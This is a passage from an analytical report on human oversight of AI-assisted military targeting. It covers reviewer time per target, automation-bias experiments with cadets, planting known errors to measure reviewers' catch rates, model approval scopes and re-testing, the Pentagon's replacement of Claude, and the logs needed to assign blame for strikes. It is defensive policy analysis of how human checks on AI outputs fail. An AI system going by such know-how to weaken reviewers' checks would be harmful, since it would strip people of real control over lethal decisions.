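| 50 | 36 minutes | 2 hours |
| 200 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 8 hours |

The military had probably reviewed many of the fixed sites long before the first day, so the first-day total does not show that anyone rushed. Early review gives analysts more time, but the information can go out of date. Each of the 700 earlier targets would need a fresh check, and the right-hand column includes no time for that.

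The averages also overstate the time available for each target for other reasons. Reviewers spend time on candidates they reject, so if they reject half of what they see, the time for each halves. An image analyst, a lawyer and a commander may each have to examine the same target. Work arrives in bursts, so a reviewer who had an hour per target in the morning may have five minutes per target by evening.

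The 38-day campaign averaged about 342 targets a day, for a total of 13,000. At that rate, the same 50 reviewers would have had about 105 minutes for each target, almost three times as long as on the first day. A force that wanted to reduce mistakes without striking fewer targets in total could have spread the first day's minor targets over the rest of the week.

The time spent on each target should also vary. Ten minutes may be enough for a launcher standing alone in a desert, but it may take several hours of observation to tell who uses a building in a town.

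### Tools that propose targets in seconds

Software now speeds up the steps before review. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a tool built on AI agents. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven Smart System and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same testimony, *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) says that synchronising targeting in Central Command's region now takes hours instead of weeks, so "seconds" presumably refers to only some steps in the process.

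Faster preparation puts pressure on review even if nobody changes the rules. If staff take an hour to prepare a target and ten minutes to review it, review is about 14% of the total time, and cutting it would save little. If software prepares the target in ten seconds, review takes up 98% of the time, and a commander who wants to go faster can only shorten the review or add reviewers.

One officer told Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus quotes this as a sign of the shrinking human role. The speed may have been harmless, because a person can confirm in a second that a box contains a truck, and an analyst who lingered over every obvious truck would have less time for harder cases. Quick acceptance becomes dangerous if someone later in the process takes it as confirmation that the truck belonged to the enemy.

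An Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender. This is the best-known claim about hasty review, and it is also disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect". They attribute the practice to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

### Cadets and the public

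Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how far people trust AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew most were better at judging when to rely on it.

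In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wingtips and tail. Participants completed five untimed practice rounds, then ten rounds of seven or ten seconds with some features obscured. They answered first in each round. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

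| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for understanding review, because it covers only rounds when the AI was wrong. It also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. By that measure, a cadet was less than half as likely as a member of the public to follow bad advice.

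This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain it, though they say they cannot prove that. Other explanations are possible. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove this difference. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been the more conscientious ones. The public sample also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

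If training is the explanation, many more people will need it. Stanley testified that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had over 1.2 million users and had trained more than 30,000 personnel, or about one user in 40.

The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine, they changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when it was described as "extensively tested" and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues reasonably treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since a tested system usually deserves more trust, although the advisers described as well tested in this experiment were no more accurate than the others. A model that passed its tests in one region and was then used in another could mislead good officers in the same way,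 because they would trust it based on tests that no longer applied.

The bottom row of the table is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's correct advice, but the true rate of rejection is probably well below 45%. The number of rounds suggests that the count includes participants who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI.

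People can also die when operators trust a system too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training that teaches officers only to doubt the machine could make such errors more likely.

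### Rare targets and rare errors

In the aircraft task, the AI was wrong about half the time, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than an analyst would have with a system that is wrong once in 100 times. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and stop searching sooner. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners, so it isn't limited to volunteers with nothing at stake.

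The base rate therefore affects military analysts as well as models. An analyst who reliably spots launchers where they are common may miss a much larger share of them where they are rare. Maven's human analysts identified 84% of objects in one comparison, but that result does not show how many they would find in an area with fewer targets, even if the images were equally clear.

The machine's mistakes are also rare targets. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. If reviewers missed errors at the rate Wolfe's participants missed rare tools, 30 would get through, compared with seven at the miss rate found when half the pictures contained a tool. Nobody has shown that these laboratory figures carry over to reviewing AI detections, but they offer a plausible explanation for what Lyell and Coiera found.

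### Hiding the machine's answer

One remedy is to have the analyst judge the image before seeing the machine's answer. Participants in the aircraft experiment answered before they saw any advice, so their error rates may be lower than those of analysts who see a labelled yellow box from the start. To test this, a useful follow-up would show half the cadets the advice first.

Hiding all of the model's output from analysts would defeat the purpose of a model that searches a whole province, because somebody would have to search the province again. A less laborious option is to show the box but hide the label and confidence score, and ask the analyst what is inside. This keeps the label and score from influencing the analyst's judgment about what an object is. It does not help find objects that the model missed, so analysts would also need to search a random selection of images with no boxes.

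Reviewers checking a building should not see its old database label either. A reviewer who opens a picture labelled "naval facility" will tend to look for signs of a navy, while one who must describe the building's use from the picture alone is more likely to notice children in a yard. A second person can then compare that description with the database.

This check takes a moderate amount of time if the force reserves it for targets where a mistake would kill many people. It fails if the analyst has learned to guess the machine's output, or if the analyst and the machine rely on the same blurred image.

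### Planting known errors

Airports test their screeners by inserting false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A force can similarly plant false detections, mistranslated calls or outdated building labels, and count how many its reviewers catch. If it plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, give or take 11 percentage points.

With that rate, a force can estimate how many real errors got through:

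total real errors ≈ real errors that reviewers caught ÷ catch rate

If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and also find 80 real ones, there were probably about 100 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 20. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A school bus labelled "tank" is too easy, and reviewers who catch every error like that may still miss a fuel truck labelled as a missile carrier.

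Planting errors also makes them less rare. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that several attempts to stop people missing rare targets had failed, but short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback had helped. A military unit could start each shift with 15 minutes of frequent planted errors, then tell the analysts which ones they had missed.

A fake target planted to test reviewers could reach a weapon, so the software should insert such targets only in a separate copy of the review queue, or withdraw them before anyone downstream can see them. Reviewers may also resent being tested during a war, and some will spend effort on spotting the fakes. These are reasons to keep the number of fakes small, but the benefit of knowing the catch rate outweighs them, because without it a force cannot tell whether its review stops most errors or hardly any.

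### Showing evidence for and against

An AI system that recommends one answer and gives reasons for it can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with an alternative, using 450 people who had to report illegal posts on a simulated social media feed. One group worked without AI, another saw a single suggested legal provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected.

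Each feed contained ten harmless posts and two that broke German criminal law. For people with AI help, the AI's advice was correct on one illegal post and wrong on the other. When it was wrong, people who saw both sides chose the correct provision more often than those who saw a single recommendation, and their wrong choices were legally closer to the correct one. The single recommendation sped up decisions when it was correct, but it did not improve the reasons people wrote for their reports, and sometimes made them worse than those written without AI.

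Some of the machine's errors in that study resemble those in intelligence work. In a near miss, the system suggests a similar but wrong provision, much as an intelligence system might label a fuel truck as a missile carrier. The evidence is still indirect, because the participants were not analysts deciding on a strike. They could also read the whole post, whereas a military reviewer often sees a few pixels or someone else's translation.

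Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested a related method without AI. They randomly assigned 50 working intelligence analysts to use or not use a technique in which they list several explanations and judge each piece of evidence against all of them. Analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits a belief, and signs that it could increase inconsistency and error.

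An AI version may work better than the manual one because software could fill in the table of evidence that analysts found tedious. But the software could also produce a weak argument for the civilian explanation and a strong one for the military explanation from a single old record. The display should therefore link every argument to its original source and date, and list missing evidence, such as when there is no image from the past year. A force should test the display with its own analysts under their usual workload before relying on it, because neither study shows how it performs when analysts have five minutes per target.

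### Limiting the pace

A limit on pace stops a system from sending reviewers more than they can check:

most targets per shift = number of reviewers × length of shift ÷ minimum time per target

If each target required at least 20 minutes of review, 50 reviewers could handle 1,800 targets in a 12-hour shift, but ten could handle only 360. A first day with 1,000 targets could still have been possible under that minimum if there were enough reviewers, which is why the missing staffing figure matters.

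Commanders can object that a launcher may fire while its target file waits in a queue. The limit should therefore let urgent threats go first and make minor fixed targets wait. An exception for troops under attack is reasonable if somebody records each use, since otherwise people may label every target urgent.

A minimum review time cannot make anyone pay attention, since a tired officer can stare at a correct-looking screen for 20 minutes without checking it. It would be better to set the pace of review by the share of planted errors a team catches. If that share falls from 80% to 60%, the team lets through twice as many real errors, and the software should send it fewer targets until the rate recovers. No armed force has published a test of such a rule.

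### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted targeting, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The concern went beyond weapons that select their own targets. Oliverio describes the growing problem as whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

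The hearing appears to be the one that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses listed for the hearing came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon, so lawmakers did not hear the two sides answer each other.

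Stanley made the military's case in his May testimony. Before Maven, he said, analysts often spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, and later had to switch between eight disconnected screens. He argued that AI could do the sifting and alert them when something appeared, leaving the judgment to people. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* lists a lighter mental burden among the benefits that proponents claim. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the Pentagon's aim as automating routine tasks so that operators can focus on what matters most.

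Stanley's argument is strong, because a person in the sixteenth hour of watching video is a poor safeguard. Whether AI leads to better checking depends on how the military uses the time it saves. An analyst who spends seven hours of an eight-hour shift searching has one hour to check 20 possible targets, or three minutes for each. If AI cuts the search to one hour, the analyst has seven hours left for checking.

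| Possible targets per shift | Time to check each |
|---|---|
| 20, as before | 21 minutes |
| 140 | 3 minutes |
| 420 | 1 minute |

The military's argument holds in the first row. The public figures suggest that armed forces have mostly used the time to handle more targets. Stanley reported that the number of users had increased fourfold and daily consumption of AI data eightfold, so the average user was taking in twice as much. This figure covers all kinds of work on the platform, so it doesn't prove that anyone checked less carefully, but Stanley gave no evidence that anyone checked more.

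Supporters also argue that better detection would save civilians directly. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if the deployment of AI on drone cameras had not been delayed, according to Kraus. A model might have spotted children near the car. But the main mistake was taking the driver, an aid worker, for a militant, and detecting a person in drone footage cannot establish whether he is a militant.

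Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called in June for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would remove the pressure from machine-made lists, but it would not fix outdated records or relieve exhausted analysts. Depending on how states defined "basis", it might also rule out software that warns of a school. The experiments better support conditions on how people use these systems, such as a minimum review time and a measured rate of catching errors, but they are too few and too artificial to show that such conditions would be enough in a war.

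Lawmakers have started to ask for details. Senator Mark Kelly pressed Pentagon officials on how much human involvement precedes a strike, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians in *Questions for Congress*.

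The share of machine outputs that reviewers reject would be especially informative and would reveal little to an enemy. If tests show that 10% of outputs are wrong and reviewers reject only 1%, they are missing at least nine in ten errors, however long they spend on each output.

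## Approving a system for a stated use and re-testing it after changes

Error rates and reviewers' catch rates describe one system under one set of conditions. Assurance means using such results to justify a claim that a system is good enough for a stated use. The claim is limited to a specific model, task, set of sensors and set of regions, with a known error rate. These limits make up the system's approved scope. A commander told only that a model is approved learns very little, because the same model may work well over a coastal plain in June and badly there in January.

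Since 2020, the Pentagon's official AI principles have called for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. The hard part is defining each use precisely enough that people can tell when they have gone beyond it.

### A sample scope for a vehicle detector

This is what an approval might look like for an invented model.

| Item | Approved scope |
|---|---|
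| Model | Version 3.1, as tested last summer |
| Task | Finding trucks and larger vehicles that stand in the open |
| Sensor | One type of satellite camera, pointing within 25 degrees of straight down |
| Region | The northern coastal plain |
| Conditions | May to September, in daylight, with little cloud |
| Threshold | 0.70 |
| Recall | 82%, give or take 5 points (205 of 250 known vehicles found) |
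| False alarms | About 3 per 100 square kilometres |
| Permitted use | Showing an analyst where to look in the original image |
| Prohibited uses | Deciding whose vehicle it is, confirming another report, declaring a road clear |
| Expiry | 30 September, or the first change that calls for a new test |

The error figures belong in the approval because analysts can use them to work out precision for the local base rate. Precision is 58% if the plain holds five vehicles per 100 square kilometres, but only 21% if it holds one. The figures are also the reason for the last prohibited use. The system has an 18% chance of missing a lone truck in the open, which is too high for someone about to send a convoy down the road.

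Satellite images carry metadata recording their location, time and sensor, so software could check most of these limits automatically. When an image falls outside them, the platform could draw the detection box in grey and label it "untested here". Without this warning, analysts would have to check the scope document themselves, which they are unlikely to do when tired and working in the middle of the night.

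A complete ban on using a model outside its approved scope would be a mistake, because a war may start where nobody has tested it. The 18th Airborne Corps could not have waited for a full set of snow tests in February 2022, and an untested model can still detect a truck that nobody would otherwise have found. It would be better to allow the grey boxes as hints on where to look, require an analyst to check each one, and exclude them from any count of evidence until the first local test.

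### Changes that call for new tests

| Change | What the old results still show | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Performance on similar scenes | Recall and false alarms on a random local sample |
| Season | Performance in the old season | The same sites in the new season |
| Sensor or angle | Very little | Recall, false alarms and calibration |
| Retraining | Which test images are hard | The new version on the same images, by type of scene |
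| Threshold | Everything, if testers kept the low-scoring detections | Usually only a recalculation |
| Underlying model | Very little about the new model | Everything, on the old test images |
| Use of the output | The error rate | Whether that rate is acceptable for the new use |

A retrained model needs to be compared with the old version vehicle by vehicle, because an overall score doesn't show which vehicles the new version has started to miss. Suppose the new version finds 212 of the 250 test vehicles, up from 205. It may have found 22 vehicles that the old version missed and missed 15 that the old version found. Chance could easily produce a net gain of seven, and if most of the 15 were fuel trucks, the update has made the model worse at finding them.

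A change of use is the easiest change to overlook because the software stays the same. A detector might be accurate enough to count lorries at a port for a weekly report, where a few errors hardly matter. If a staff officer then copies its detections into a list of possible targets, each error becomes more serious even though the error rate is the same.

Requiring full tests after every change would prevent some useful practices. In Somalia, the Maven team retrained its models six times in about a week, and a three-month approval for each version would have ended the experiment. One solution is to approve a developer's process for building and testing models, then rely on it to check each new version.

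### What NGA accredits

The US accreditation scheme for geospatial models takes roughly this approach. Whitworth announced the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM) as a pilot in 2024, and NGA has accredited two models under it. According to NGA (2024), accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". By that description, AGAIM examines the developer's method and does not itself measure the model's error rate in a given region. The scheme also has criteria for accuracy and reliability, so evaluators presumably look at the developer's results too, but it is unclear what counts as a pass.

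Examining a developer's procedures is sensible for models that change every week, because a developer with good ones is more likely to notice that an update has made the model worse. But a force still needs test results from another region before it relies on the model there.

Whitworth justified the scheme by saying that if the United States misidentifies an object, it might have to make "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*. He hoped the scheme would lead to common standards across the Pentagon, and NGA also expected accreditation to speed up the adoption of AI. The two aims are compatible as long as nobody treats accreditation as approval for every region.

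In May 2026, SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported that NGA had launched a "computer vision model accreditation campaign", which puts participating companies' algorithms through a 90-day validation process. The campaign looks like an expansion of AGAIM, though the article does not use that name. Companies that pass could have an advantage in bidding for contracts, because buyers would regard their models as vetted for operational use.

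Ninety days is probably enough to inspect a developer's procedures and run a model on images that NGA already has, but it is too short to collect new images in more than one or two seasons. The commercial reward usefully encourages companies to submit to the process, but it also encourages them to advertise a pass as broadly as they can. NGA could prevent this by printing the tested regions, sensors and seasons on every certificate.

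### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

In 2025 NGA began labeling some intelligence products "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth said the label means no human hands have touched the product, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. He wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so they could ask further questions. The label also shows which steps a machine carried out, for example whether it interpreted the image or only distributed the result. Software fills in these details from information about each product.

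The label is an improvement because a reader who knows that no person has looked at an image can ask someone to look. NGA told Breaking Defense that it could not release the template or its full wording. As officials have described it, the label covers the machine's role but not the model's version, its error rate or whether the image falls within an approved scope. A more useful label might read: "Version 3.1. Tested in this region and season. About six in ten such detections are correct. Image four hours old."

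Readers may also draw the wrong conclusion when the label is missing. A product might carry no label because an analyst handled it, even if the analyst accepted the machine's box after one second and the machine did nearly all the analysis. The label could also be lost when another platform imports the detection and keeps only its location and category.

Whitworth said that for targeting, warning and safe navigation, a human may need to double-check the model. A label cannot ensure this check happens, but software could keep labelled products off target lists until an analyst has checked them.

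### Britain and NATO

Britain has a single directive for all defence AI, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It requires AI to comply with the law and with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability, according to a summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. It also covers safety, security and assurance. The ministry's 2022 AI policy, which set out the principles, explains reliability as performing within acceptable limits, an idea close to an approved scope. The ministry must keep testing whether systems meet those limits, particularly when they learn or move to new contexts.

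The British rules are broader than AGAIM, which concerns geospatial models. Under these rules, each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Being accountable for a system gives an officer a reason to ask where it was tested.

It is harder to tell how well this works. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*. The research aggregator Pulse Augur lists a 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow on the practical difficulties of applying the first part, which suggests that the principles are hard to turn into tests. For example, if a rule requires a vehicle detector to be "reliable", someone still has to decide whether 82% recall is enough.

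NATO's 2021 AI strategy uses similar language, calling for well-defined use cases and for testing within them. NATO's version of Maven Smart System has passed technical and security checks, and the American colonel in charge took this to mean it could be used for "everything". Approval that broad is reasonable for a computer network, but no accuracy test could support it, because NATO's territory runs from Arctic Norway to southern Turkey.

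The technical requirements may include error rates that NATO keeps secret. Even so, the alliance has a problem that a single country does not, because a supplier or an ally may update a model that many members use. Each member then has to learn of the change before it can decide which of its own tests to repeat.

### Less oversight of tests, faster deployment

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 people to about 45. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee tests of major systems under realistic conditions, independently of the officials who buy them. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still have their own testers. The effect on Maven Smart System, which was about to become a permanent programme, is unclear, but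 a smaller office can examine fewer programmes.

The Pentagon's AI strategy followed in one of three memoranda dated 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, as GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports. Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the Pentagon would treat as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

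Troops who wait a year for a useful tool run risks, but a test that keeps a bad model out of use reduces operational risk. A waiver of testing should therefore state which error rate will remain unknown and who accepts not knowing it.

In its strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered the services to submit catalogues of their data, across all levels of classification, within 30 days. These catalogues could help testers find the data they need, such as winter radar images of a certain coast.

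The strategy also requires the Pentagon to adopt the leading AI companies' new models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that a presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated this requirement. The memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to carry it out and provided no money for it.

### Replacing Claude

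The largest known change to Maven Smart System's language tools came from a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and set a six-month handover. The war with Iran began within days, and Central Command used Claude through Maven during the campaign.

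The argument was about which uses were permitted, not how accurate the model was. A use can be lawful even if nobody has tested the model for it, so a contract that allows every lawful use leaves the Pentagon to decide which uses to approve.

The replacement of Claude now appears complete. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic, and that everything on Maven Smart System had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, said that the Pentagon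 had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

On 11 October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. According to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

A federal judge in San Francisco found one of the two designations of Anthropic unlawful in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was considering a further appeal. If the Pentagon did use Claude again, it would probably use a newer version, so it could not simply reuse its old test results.

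### Which test results survive the switch

| Earlier result | Does it still hold with a new language model? |
|---|---|
| Recall of the computer-vision models | Yes, unless the language model filters or ranks their detections |
| Share of relevant documents that the search tool finds | Yes, if the search tool is the same and the new model does not write its own queries |
| Rate of invented or distorted claims in summaries | No |
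| Translation errors | No, if the language model did the translating |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | No, because the new errors may be of different kinds |
| Security approval | No, each model needs its own |

How much the Pentagon needed to re-test therefore depends on what Claude had been doing. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described it as closer to a chatbot that sat on top of other software and had no connection to weapons. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used it through Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If a language model helps to rank targets, testers have to check the ranking as well as the summaries, because the ranking can be poor even when the summaries contain no errors.

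A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple. Kahn was more worried about the users, who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong and would look for those mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

More errors could therefore get past reviewers at first, even with a better model. Suppose the old model made 80 errors in 1,000 summaries and experienced reviewers caught 75% of them, missing 20. The new model makes only 60 errors in the same number of summaries, but 40 are of an unfamiliar kind that reviewers catch 40% of the time. They miss 24 of those and five of the familiar kind, for a total of 29. The number should fall as reviewers learn, and showing them real mistakes by the new model before the switch would help.

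Using several models multiplies the testing required. Sankar said that people who build applications on the platform pick the models they use. If four models each had a new version every month, there would be 48 versions a year. If analysts used each version for ten tasks, there would be 480 combinations of version and task to test. An approval should therefore name the task and the exact version of the model. The platform should keep using that version until the next one has passed the same test.

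### The argument over speed

Officials have good reasons to change models quickly. Michael said the Pentagon was wrong to rely on any single company's model, because the leader in AI changes every month and troops could be left with a model that had fallen behind. The dispute with Anthropic also showed that a supplier can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the quality of its model.

They also point to results. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike, so the planner must depend on checks that other people made earlier. Harper reports that Stanley credited the soldiers, sailors and airmen who use Maven with rebuilding their working methods around it. They could not have done that with software still in a laboratory.

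Slow approval can lead to more errors. If a platform produces 1,000 summaries a day and a new model would cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, a 90-day approval means 4,500 errors that an immediate switch would have avoided. But if the new model is worse at, say, Sudanese Arabic, switching early would add errors, and nobody can tell which case applies without a test.

Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this. They write that removing old barriers was overdue, but that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts. On 1 May it raised the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation infrastructure, staff or legal capacity. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They argue that haste can defeat its own purpose, because troops stop using a tool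 when its failures surprise them.

Some of their evidence is dated. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions, but newer models are much better. Their main argument does not depend on those figures, because a model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular task.

Michael's evidence for the replacements was that Maven's users liked recent versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Users see the outputs every day, so they may be right about quality, but they cannot easily notice when a summary leaves out a relevant report. Sankar's "no operational impact" could mean that error rates stayed the same, or only that the work continued without interruption.

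Thirty days can be enough for testing if the tests already exist. To tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, testers would usually need about 400 outputs from each of the two models on the same documents. Checking all 800 outputs at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours, or a week for five people. Collecting the documents and agreeing on the right answers would take much longer, but a force has to do that only once for each task, then add some new material for each later test so that it does not go stale.

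Computing power may be a tighter limit. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, the research official, said the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. Tests on classified data also need secure computers, so they may have to compete with daily operations for the same machines.

The safest way to change models is to run the old and new ones side by side on live questions for a few weeks, with analysts acting only on the old model's answers until the comparison is complete. The Pentagon had time to do this on Maven Smart System during the six-month handover. Michael and Sankar did not mention a comparison when they described the switch.

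## Who answers for an error

If a model's mistake leads to a strike on the wrong building, responsibility is hard to assign because at least seven parties had some part in it.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know | Its duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Target records and their dates | When someone last compared a record with a new image | Keep records current and pass on corrections |
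| Model developer | Training data and labels | Where the training images came from and what the model gets wrong | Disclose known weaknesses |
| Platform company | What the screen shows and which databases it draws on | Whether dates and warnings survive an import | Display them, and report faults |
| Approving office | The approved scope | Which regions and sensors nobody has tested | Limit use to what the tests support |
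| Analyst | Whether a detection enters a target file | What the original image shows | Check it and report doubts |
| Commander | Whether and when to strike | What the file lacks, and how little time staff had | Verify the target as far as is feasible |
| State | Rules, money, staff and deadlines | All of the above, if it asks | Obey the law of war, investigate and make amends |

The hypothetical vehicle detector is approved only for the northern coastal plain in summer, but an army uses it over the inland hills in November. The model marks a lorry, an analyst accepts the detection, a planner adds an old record of militia traffic on that road, and a strike kills a farmer.

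The developer and the approving office can both point out that the army used the model outside its approved scope. The platform company can reply that the army chose which regions to switch on. The analyst confirmed only that the object was a lorry, which was correct. The data owner had dated its record correctly, but the date was lost during an import. The commander saw two pieces of evidence and no warning. These defences can all be true, so asking each party whether it did its job won't explain the death. Investigators have to find out who switched the model on inland and which step dropped the date.

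### Logs that would settle it

| Disputed point | What the log has to hold |
|---|---|
| Was the model outside its approved scope? | Model version, sensor, place and date of the image, and the approval then in force |
| Did a warning appear? | The screen as the user saw it, with the time |
| Did the analyst check the source? | When the analyst opened the original image, and for how long |
| Had anyone doubted the label? | Every note and correction in any connected tool, and who received it |
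| What did the commander have? | The target file as it stood at approval, before later edits |
| Did anyone relax a rule? | The name, time and reason for each lowered threshold or skipped check |

Complete logs would be easy to store. At 50 megabytes a target, logs for the 13,000 targets of the 2026 campaign against Iran would take up 650 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Neither the command nor the supplier should be able to edit the logs, so an outside office should hold a copy.

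Logs can record that a warning stayed on a screen for four seconds, but not whether a tired officer took it in. They also make it easy to blame the last person who clicked rather than the person who set an impossible deadline, whose decision isn't in the log. Investigators should therefore examine orders and staffing as well.

Such records could do much to establish who was responsible for the Minab school strike. Public accounts blame either commanders who ignored warnings about old data or staff who trusted Maven too much. The New Arab reports that the warnings were in the Pentagon's target-development platform. If an alert appeared on the school's file and an officer dismissed it, much of the blame belongs to that officer and to whoever was demanding targets. If the alert was a banner shown on every Iranian target, or never reached Maven Smart System, more of the blame belongs to the people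 who designed and approved the software.

### What the law of war requires

The law of war applies to an attack whatever software the attacker used. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, explains the main rules. The rule of distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian buildings from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so military use ten years earlier is not enough. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a school is civilian.

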